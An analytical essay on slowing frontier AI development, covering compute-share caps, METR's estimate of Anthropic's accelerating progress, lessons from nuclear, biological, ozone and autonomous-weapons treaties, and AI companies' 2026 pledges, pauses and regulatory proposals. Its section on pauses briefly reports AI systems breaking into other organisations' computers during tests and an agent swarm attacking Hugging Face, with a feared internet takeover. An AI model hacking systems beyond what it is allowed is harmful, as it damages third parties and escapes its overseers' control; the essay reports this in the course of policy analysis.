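*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company record every job its chips run and publish how much of its compute goes to research on new capabilities, to customers and to safety. Independent auditors would check the records. A pacing rule could then cap the share for capabilities research. In the paper's example, this share falls from about two-thirds to a fifth, and the freed chips serve customers or do safety research. This might be easier to accept than switching chips off, because the company could still earn money from its hardware.

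Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by a year, a delay they consider too short to make the world safe. They admit the basic version of their audit wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but think further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

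A company could instead promise to use only older models in its own research. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap about as good as such a delay or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap would slow research immediately, while a delay would do more in the long run to keep AI from speeding up its own development. To check a delay, however, auditors would have to know which model did the work as well as how many chips it used.

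#### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR has tried to measure how fast Anthropic is improving its AI. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal test scores and training data and interviewing its staff. METR's best guess was that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and ruled out extra computing power as the explanation.

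This is a problem for anyone who hopes to control the pace of AI development by counting chips. If METR is right, a government that had frozen Anthropic's chip supply a year earlier might still have seen faster progress than it expected. Outsiders might also have missed the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that it is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic hasn't released.

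Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that popular forecasts based on METR's tests exaggerate how much AI can do in practice. It cites data from OpenAI and Google that show AI completing much shorter tasks in messy, real work than the forecasts predict. If so, a treaty relying on such forecasts could stop development too early.

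Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, which could settle some of these disputes. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's 80 per cent estimate from the public report, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. A Chinese official deciding whether American developers had slowed down would have much less reason to trust it.

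## What earlier agreements on dangerous technology show

American and Soviet diplomats faced a similar lack of trust in 1946, when they tried and failed to agree on who should control atomic energy. Pessimists about AI can cite that failure, while optimists can cite later nuclear treaties and the treaty that protected the ozone layer. We can compare these cases by asking whether the rivals feared the same thing, whether anyone could check compliance, how much the parties gave up, and who enforced the rules.

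| | Shared fear? | Checks | What the parties gave up | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan (1946, failed)** | Partly | An international authority would have owned the mines and plants | The American monopoly and the Soviet bomb project | Security Council, without a veto |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968)** | Yes, of more nuclear states | Inspections, at first mainly of declared sites | Nuclear weapons, except for five states | Security Council and pressure from allies |
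| **Biological Weapons Convention (1972)** | Partly | None | Weapons of doubtful military use | Security Council, with a veto |
| **Montreal Protocol (1987)** | Yes | National reports and air samples | Chemicals that had substitutes | Trade bans, with payments to poorer countries |
| **Autonomous weapons (talks since 2014)** | No | None agreed | Nothing yet | Nobody yet |

### The Baruch Plan and the order of disarmament

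In mid-1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. A group of American officials and scientists, led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, had concluded that inspectors alone could not keep atomic energy peaceful. The same plants could make reactor fuel or bombs, so an inspector would have to guess what the owner intended. The group proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Anyone else who operated such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

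The financier Bernard Baruch took a stricter version to the United Nations in June. Under his plan, violators would be sure to face punishment, no country could use a veto to protect them, and the United States would dispose of its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy every existing one within three months, then work out the controls. He also refused to give up the veto.

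Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to hand over its uranium and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs and had only promised to give them up. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs without knowing what the Soviet Union was building. Each side asked the other to take a risk it would not take itself. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

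A better timetable might not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, and many historians doubt he would have given it up on any terms.

Rivals in AI could stop training on the same day, so neither would have to stop first. But they would have to declare their data centres before anyone could check that they had stopped. If the talks then collapsed, each government would have a list of the other's data centres that it could use to choose targets.

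### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is usually credited with limiting the spread. It let the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Every other state that joined renounced nuclear weapons, accepted inspections and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built bombs. North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

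The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did much less to restrain the United States and the Soviet Union than to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The world's stock of warheads grew from roughly 38,000 in 1970, when the treaty took effect, to about 70,000 in 1986. It has since fallen to about 12,000, mainly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow made separate agreements. An AI treaty modelled on this one would have the United States and China stop everyone else from building frontier models while they kept racing each other. Such a treaty would suit both countries and be far easier to negotiate than one that slowed them down.

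Inspections under the treaty could also miss secret weapons work, because inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret bomb programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then drew up a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each state decides whether to accept it. Force had not stopped Iraq either. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq responded by putting more people and money into its secret work.

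It is hard to say how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty has helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states low. Many countries never wanted a bomb, and others relied on American protection. In the 1970s the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to give up their nuclear ambitions. Both depended on it for their defence, which gave it far more leverage over them than it has over China.

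### A ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and its officials saw little military use for germs, which are hard to control and might give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

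The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but Vladimir Pasechnik, the first senior insider to reach the West, did not defect until 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

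This programme shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers. It had tens of thousands of staff, yet its main secrets stayed hidden for about 15 years. At the odds assumed in the earlier example of a secret AI project, a programme of that size would almost certainly have leaked. But its staff lived in a closed society and had good reason to fear speaking out, and many knew only their own part of the work.

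Without inspectors, the United States also couldn't prove it had stopped. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had been sure the Americans had a secret programme too, until he visited their old facilities in 1991. A government that kept its promise on AI could face the same suspicion, and its rival's engineers might feel justified in cheating.

In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added visits to laboratories. It argued that the visits would expose the secrets of its defence researchers and drug companies without catching violators. AI companies could make the same objection, but inspection and commercial secrecy can coexist. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers private industry, and American chemical manufacturers helped work out its rules. Inspectors have since made thousands of visits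 to commercial plants.

### How the ozone treaty made joining pay

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were profitable chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had settled what caused the hole. At first they agreed only to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, but they later agreed to phase them out completely.

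The treaty restricts trade in these chemicals with countries that have not joined, so a country that refused to join risked losing suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from the early 1990s, money from a fund that has since paid out billions of dollars. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals they agreed to control. MIRI's draft treaty on AI would use chips as a similar incentive.

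Limiting CFCs also required little sacrifice. Before the Montreal Protocol was signed, American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would prevent so many cancers that it would be worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did it. A country in that position does not face a prisoner's dilemma and has little need to trust the others. DuPont, the largest producer, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986. It could sell substitutes, and it had good reason to want its foreign competitors under the same rules. In the payoff tables for AI, by contrast, a state that holds back while its rival races always does worse than if it had raced too.

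Air samples can reveal violations of the Montreal Protocol, but they would not reveal a secret AI training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although governments had reported no production since 2010. A second team traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

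### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

AI is already the subject of one long attempt at arms control. In July 2015, six months after signing a letter on AI research with Musk, Hawking signed another that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The letter warned that if any major military power pressed ahead with such weapons, a global arms race would be virtually inevitable, and that the weapons would become cheap and common because they needed no rare materials.

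An autonomous weapon picks its own targets, so the person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A drone whose pilot decides when to fire is not an autonomous weapon. A ban would be hard to check because public information often doesn't show how far humans were involved in a particular attack, and an autonomous drone and a piloted one could differ only in their software.

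The talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to a 2013 decision that led to informal meetings of experts in each of the next three years. A formal group of government experts took over after 2016. According to United Nations (2025), the parties told this group in 2023 to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, but left open whether it would be binding. The UN General Assembly later urged them to complete these elements with a view to negotiations. A United Nations transcript records that the experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

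On 29 October, in a General Assembly committee, 163 countries voted for the CCW to move on to negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that nine abstained and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The resolution asked for "an instrument", a word that also covers voluntary guidelines. Fewer countries supported binding rules, around 100 according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

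#### The review conference of November 2026

The vote did not bind the CCW. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The parties met in Geneva from 16 November for their seventh review conference. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years to produce a draft protocol.

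Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the last night. Countries that wanted a treaty had already given up the word "protocol". At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft still called for the parties to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but Reuters also reported that Russian opposition had weakened the outcome.

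The talks have not yet limited any weapons, and the parties now have until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group can recommend making it a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), and the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. In a press release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward. But Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute published the 2015 letter, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states had settled for talking about the problem for a fourteenth year.

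Opposition to a new protocol had more causes than human nature or the rivalry between the United States and China. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which summarises a report in The Guardian, says that China supported the protocol or was at least open to one. China risked little by this while Russia was certain to object. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. Even so, the United States didn't want to be bound and pointed instead to that week's talks between Trump and Xi on human control. The position of Britain, France and Germany is unclear, because the report lists them among the opponents of a binding law but also says that European states were open to a protocol.

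Countries that want a ban could negotiate one among themselves, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. Such treaties can still do good by getting minefields cleared and perhaps making a weapon less acceptable. A similar treaty on frontier AI would leave out the United States and China, whose companies are building it.

### Why AI is harder to limit

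#### Who owns the technology

Governments ran the nuclear and biological programmes, so a president could end one by giving an order. Frontier AI belongs mainly to companies with investors, customers and lobbyists, and an American president might need a new law to stop them. An agreement is still possible, since the Montreal Protocol also restricted private companies. Private ownership may even help if AI companies are willing, as DuPont was, to accept limits that also bind their competitors.

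#### What the technology earns

Nuclear warheads earn no revenue, and CFC makers had substitutes to sell. An AI developer would have to give up a better version of its main product, and its only substitute would be the version it already has. A limit on new models would therefore cost companies and their customers more than the ozone treaty did. Payments might make up for some of this loss, but it would be hard to estimate what a more capable model would have been worth.

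#### How quickly it changes

A limit can become obsolete even when everyone obeys it. In the 1972 SALT I agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers. They did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, so both countries added more warheads per missile and their arsenals kept growing. A cap on training compute could also become obsolete if better algorithms let developers train more capable models without exceeding it.

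The parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already controls. The new limits then bind all of them without another round of ratification. An AI treaty would need a process at least as quick, but the United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them.

#### Where the danger begins

Nuclear inspectors have a rough threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount from which the IAEA can't rule out that somebody could make a bomb. AI has no such figure, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, uncertainty about a threshold caused cooperation to collapse. The ozone treaty is more encouraging, since governments didn't know exactly how much CFC pollution would be too much either. They could start with a modest cut and tighten it because ozone loss was gradual. That approach would fail if AI became uncontrollable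 before anyone had clear evidence of the danger.

### Agreements between enemies

Optimists can point out that the Cold War rivals also distrusted each other and still reached agreements. In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The Americans wanted seven visits a year and the Soviets offered no more than three. Each side could detect the other kinds of test from a distance, so the ban didn't require inspectors. This favours starting AI agreements with what outsiders can already see, such as very large data centres.

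Pessimists object that most of these agreements limited weapons that both sides had already built. Each side knew roughly what it was giving up and had enough missiles left to deter an attack. A pact on superintelligence would require governments to give up something that nobody has and that some of them think would make its owner dominant. Rivals have banned weapons in advance, but usually weapons they didn't much want. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, for example, took away little that armies needed.

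The best answer to this objection is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A country with good enough missile defences might strike first and survive the retaliation, so the United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other would gain a decisive advantage by building them. Before either had built many, they agreed to limit themselves to two sites each, later reduced to one, and the treaty lasted 30 years.

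The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived a violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet Union denied the breach for six years, then admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States had time to argue because a missile defence took years to build. An AI developer that secretly restarted training might finish within months, which would leave its rivals less time to settle a dispute.

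Restraint was also easier under the treaty than it would be under a pact on AI, because many experts doubted that the defences would work and both countries could save money by not building them. In 2002 the United States withdrew, as the treaty allowed, because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. The treaty did eventually fail because of a commitment problem, but only after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

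### How much a few famous cases can prove

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a country can hide cheating on an enormous scale when a treaty has no inspectors. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows that enemies can agree to forgo a weapon they each fear. Each is a single example, which is enough to prove that an outcome is possible but not to show how likely it is for AI.

Even the scoring of these agreements as successes or failures is doubtful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty looks like a success if judged by the number of nuclear states, but a disappointment if judged by the number of warheads. If the ozone and non-proliferation treaties count as successes and the other three cases in the table as failures, the success rate is 40 per cent. But even if the cases were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 5 to 85 per cent.

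The best-known agreements on dangerous technology aren't a random sample, because people remember the triumphs and the disasters. Governments also choose what to negotiate about, and they sign most readily when they give up little by accepting a ban. The list of signed treaties therefore probably makes agreement look easier than it would be for a technology that both sides badly want. But histories of arms control seldom mention the weapons that rivals lost interest in and never built, so the list may also make restraint look rarer than it is.

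## What competing developers have done

AI companies' own record is short, but it is a more direct guide to how they will behave than treaties about warheads and refrigerants. The companies have made several promises about slowing down since 2023, and in 2026 two of them slowed down temporarily.

The three views of the race lead to different predictions. If rivalry defeats agreement, companies should hold back only when they lose little by it, and abandon a promise when a competitor gets close. If order has to come from a leader, the company in front should give up part of its lead to work on safety. If agreement is possible, rivals should accept limits on condition that the others do too, and should let outsiders check. Promises are easy to make, so the sales and research time that companies give up are better evidence of which view is right.

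### Promises before the summer of 2026

OpenAI's 2018 charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes, commits the company to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, who started xAI the same year. No developer paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them, but each company chose its own thresholds. In February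 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A pessimist would have predicted the February change, in which a company known for caution gave up a promise because of its rivals. The change also fits the view that only a leader can be careful without falling behind.

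By June both leading American developers had said that the pace of AI should be a collective decision. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argued that the decision should not be up to "any one lab, company, or special interest group". Anthropic went a little further and said, as Felstead reports, that it would expect to slow down or pause if its closest competitors did so too and could prove it. The wording "we expect that we would" leaves Anthropic room to change course, and no system existed that could verify a pause. Neither statement required the companies to do anything differently.

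The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in late July. Both companies could easily accept it because it asked the government for tools and made no demands of the companies. Its most visible effect on company policy was that Amodei borrowed its name for an essay about six weeks later.

Fortune (2026) reported that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks that summer. This was one of the year's longer interruptions, but it was not voluntary, so it is not evidence of the company's restraint.

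### Pauses after the incidents

Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their work. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* and an Anthropic post of 31 August describe the first two pauses in this table:

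| Pause | What stopped | What went ahead during it or soon after |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | Training to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | The release of GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
| **Anthropic, August** | Outside tests of its models' hacking skills, and riskier training tasks, for several weeks | The release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
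| **OpenAI, September** | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Customers' use of models already released |
| **Anthropic, November to January** | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research, and the release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |

The first three pauses came after something had gone wrong. A company whose product breaks into strangers' computers could face lawsuits and lose customers, so it has good reason to stop the product even if it cares nothing about the pace of AI. These pauses show that developers will stop when their own systems misbehave badly enough, but they don't show that developers will stop to keep an agreement with a rival.

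In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Two months later it wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but it did not estimate the cost or say how long the pause had lasted. ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models despite the public calls to slow down.

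### Amodei's first essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers and using them to attack other computers.

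He also argued that the 2023 pause letter had made little sense because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable argument for slowing down later rather than earlier, but Anthropic was also further behind in 2023 and had more to lose by waiting.

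The essay proposed three steps, which didn't have to happen strictly in order. In the first, each frontier developer would let independent evaluators work inside the company. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step alone, and he stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

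Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all expressed support the same day. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators, which Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers significant because OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival. Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive; ETV Bharat reported three days later that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He may have been right that a company can be careful on its own, but that doesn't help a company worried about what its competitors are doing.

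### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator would have roughly the same access as an employee. The evaluator would report incidents, examine how the company trained its models, and check whether it followed its own safety rules. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. He considers evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down because someone inside the company might be able to tell when a training run started or what an unreleased model is doing, which an outsider who only tests finished models can't.

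Both companies have let evaluators in, but their access seems to be narrower than promised. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies aren't giving evaluators the full access of an employee, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. This obstacle would be much worse for inspectors sent by a rival government. Anthropic found it difficult to give full access even to evaluators it had chosen and has no reason to think work for a competitor.

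On 29 September the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, companies sign the accord voluntarily, and it covers their internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his own for the whole industry. Including Meta and xAI matters because an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic alone would leave out companies that could overtake them. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and an auditor can only hold a company to the rules it already has.

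### The two proposals of 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals a few hours apart on 30 November. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which came first, asks Congress to pass a law. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, asks developers to adopt common standards.

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
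|---|---|---|
| **Whom it would cover** | Frontier developers in the United States | AI developers in general |
| **When the rules would apply** | When a company starts to train, use or sell a new frontier model | When a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability |
| **What a developer would have to do** | Assess the risks, accept outside tests and evaluators, and wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors | Show that it has sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor the model |
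| **Who could stop a developer** | A government agency | Not specified |
| **Figures** | A wait of 60 to 90 days at first | None |

Amodei's five principles would give the government far more power over AI. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it, and to disclose serious incidents. Every frontier developer would have to let government agencies or licensed testers examine each model, and a regulator could block a training run, internal use or a release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

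The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. An agency could extend the wait, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that safety work would be exempt. The fifth would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but he would let an agency set the levels.

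He wants the federal law to be a minimum, so that states could pass stricter laws in most areas. He would also leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had obeyed the federal law. A company that only wanted a weak national law to shield it from stricter state laws would probably have left these conditions out.

OpenAI's proposal is shorter and vaguer than Amodei's, but one of its ideas goes further. Altman and Brockman argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that reliably does what people intend, if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They therefore want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Under their second principle, developers could pass each capability level only after showing that their safeguards were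 good enough. They propose measuring these levels with perplexity and other tests, although perplexity has weaknesses as a speed limit.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might play. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and admitted that the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had already raised the possibility of an agreed yearly limit on the growth of AI capabilities, but three and a half years later the company still hasn't suggested a number.

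Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its own future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same. It would be hard to show that a company had broken this promise, because a developer that went ahead would presumably believe, or at least claim, that humans were still in control.

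One passage in OpenAI's post supports the optimists. The company complains that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. This puts it in the position of a player in an assurance game, who would hold back if it could see the others doing the same. OpenAI has also published its perplexity figures, which it considers commercially sensitive, so it has made a small sacrifice to let rivals see its progress.

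### What Anthropic gave up

Amodei's essay also announced several steps Anthropic had taken on its own. The most prominent was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the most expensive stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if the company was not satisfied by January.

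Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It now trains and runs its most sensitive models on restricted clusters. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Anthropic had reason to do some of this anyway, since better security protects its property as well as the public, but moving more than 100 people with rare skills off work that improves its products is harder to explain as self-interest.

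Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks the delay achieves very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects his model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments in the meantime, and what they learn will improve the delayed training run.

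Amodei and Lifland could both be right because they are measuring different things. Anthropic may lose six weeks of sales of its next model while the most dangerous AI arrives almost as soon as before. If so, this was a poor bargain as a way of pacing AI, even if it was sincere, though the better security may be worth having anyway.

#### How a waiting period works

Anthropic is also testing a shorter version of the waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to require. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model in research to make later models more capable.

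Suppose a new model makes a company's research g times as fast as it was with the previous model. If the company waits w days before using it, it does w days of research at the old speed. With the new model, it could have done the same work in w/g days, so waiting delays its research by w − w/g days.

| Length of the wait | Days lost if the new model speeds up research by 20% | Days lost if it doubles the speed |
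|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | 2.3 | 7 |
| **60 days** | 10 | 30 |
| **90 days** | 15 | 45 |

Four improvements of 20 per cent would roughly double the speed of research, and METR thinks Anthropic's rate of progress rose by about that much in a year. At that rate, a company that has to wait 14 days loses only a couple of days per model, but the losses add up, and they grow if AI takes over more of the work. Such a rule would slow a company most when its research was accelerating fastest.

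Lifland's more detailed model gives larger delays than the six-week postponement. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, he estimates that it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they generously assume that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States could not safely slow down for that long without an agreement with China.

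A waiting period also costs a company less than a late launch, because the company can sell the new model while it waits. However, someone has to decide what counts as capabilities research. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might make it both safer and more useful.

#### Whether anyone can tell

Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway.

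Some evidence counts against this suspicion. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. A false statement in a prospectus can be illegal, so even the blog's author believes Anthropic postponed something. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post thought an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them see its training schedule and publish what they found.

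### Revenue, shareholders and the companies that carry on

Anthropic gave up more by holding back Mythos than it did with the six-week delay. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Like any delayed release, this slowed the company's sales more than it slowed AI development. But it is the clearest case of a leading developer giving up some of its lead for safety, as the second view of the race would predict.

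Anthropic may find it harder to do this again now that it has public shareholders. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. It warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Shareholders who bought expecting fast growth may object if safety measures often have these effects.

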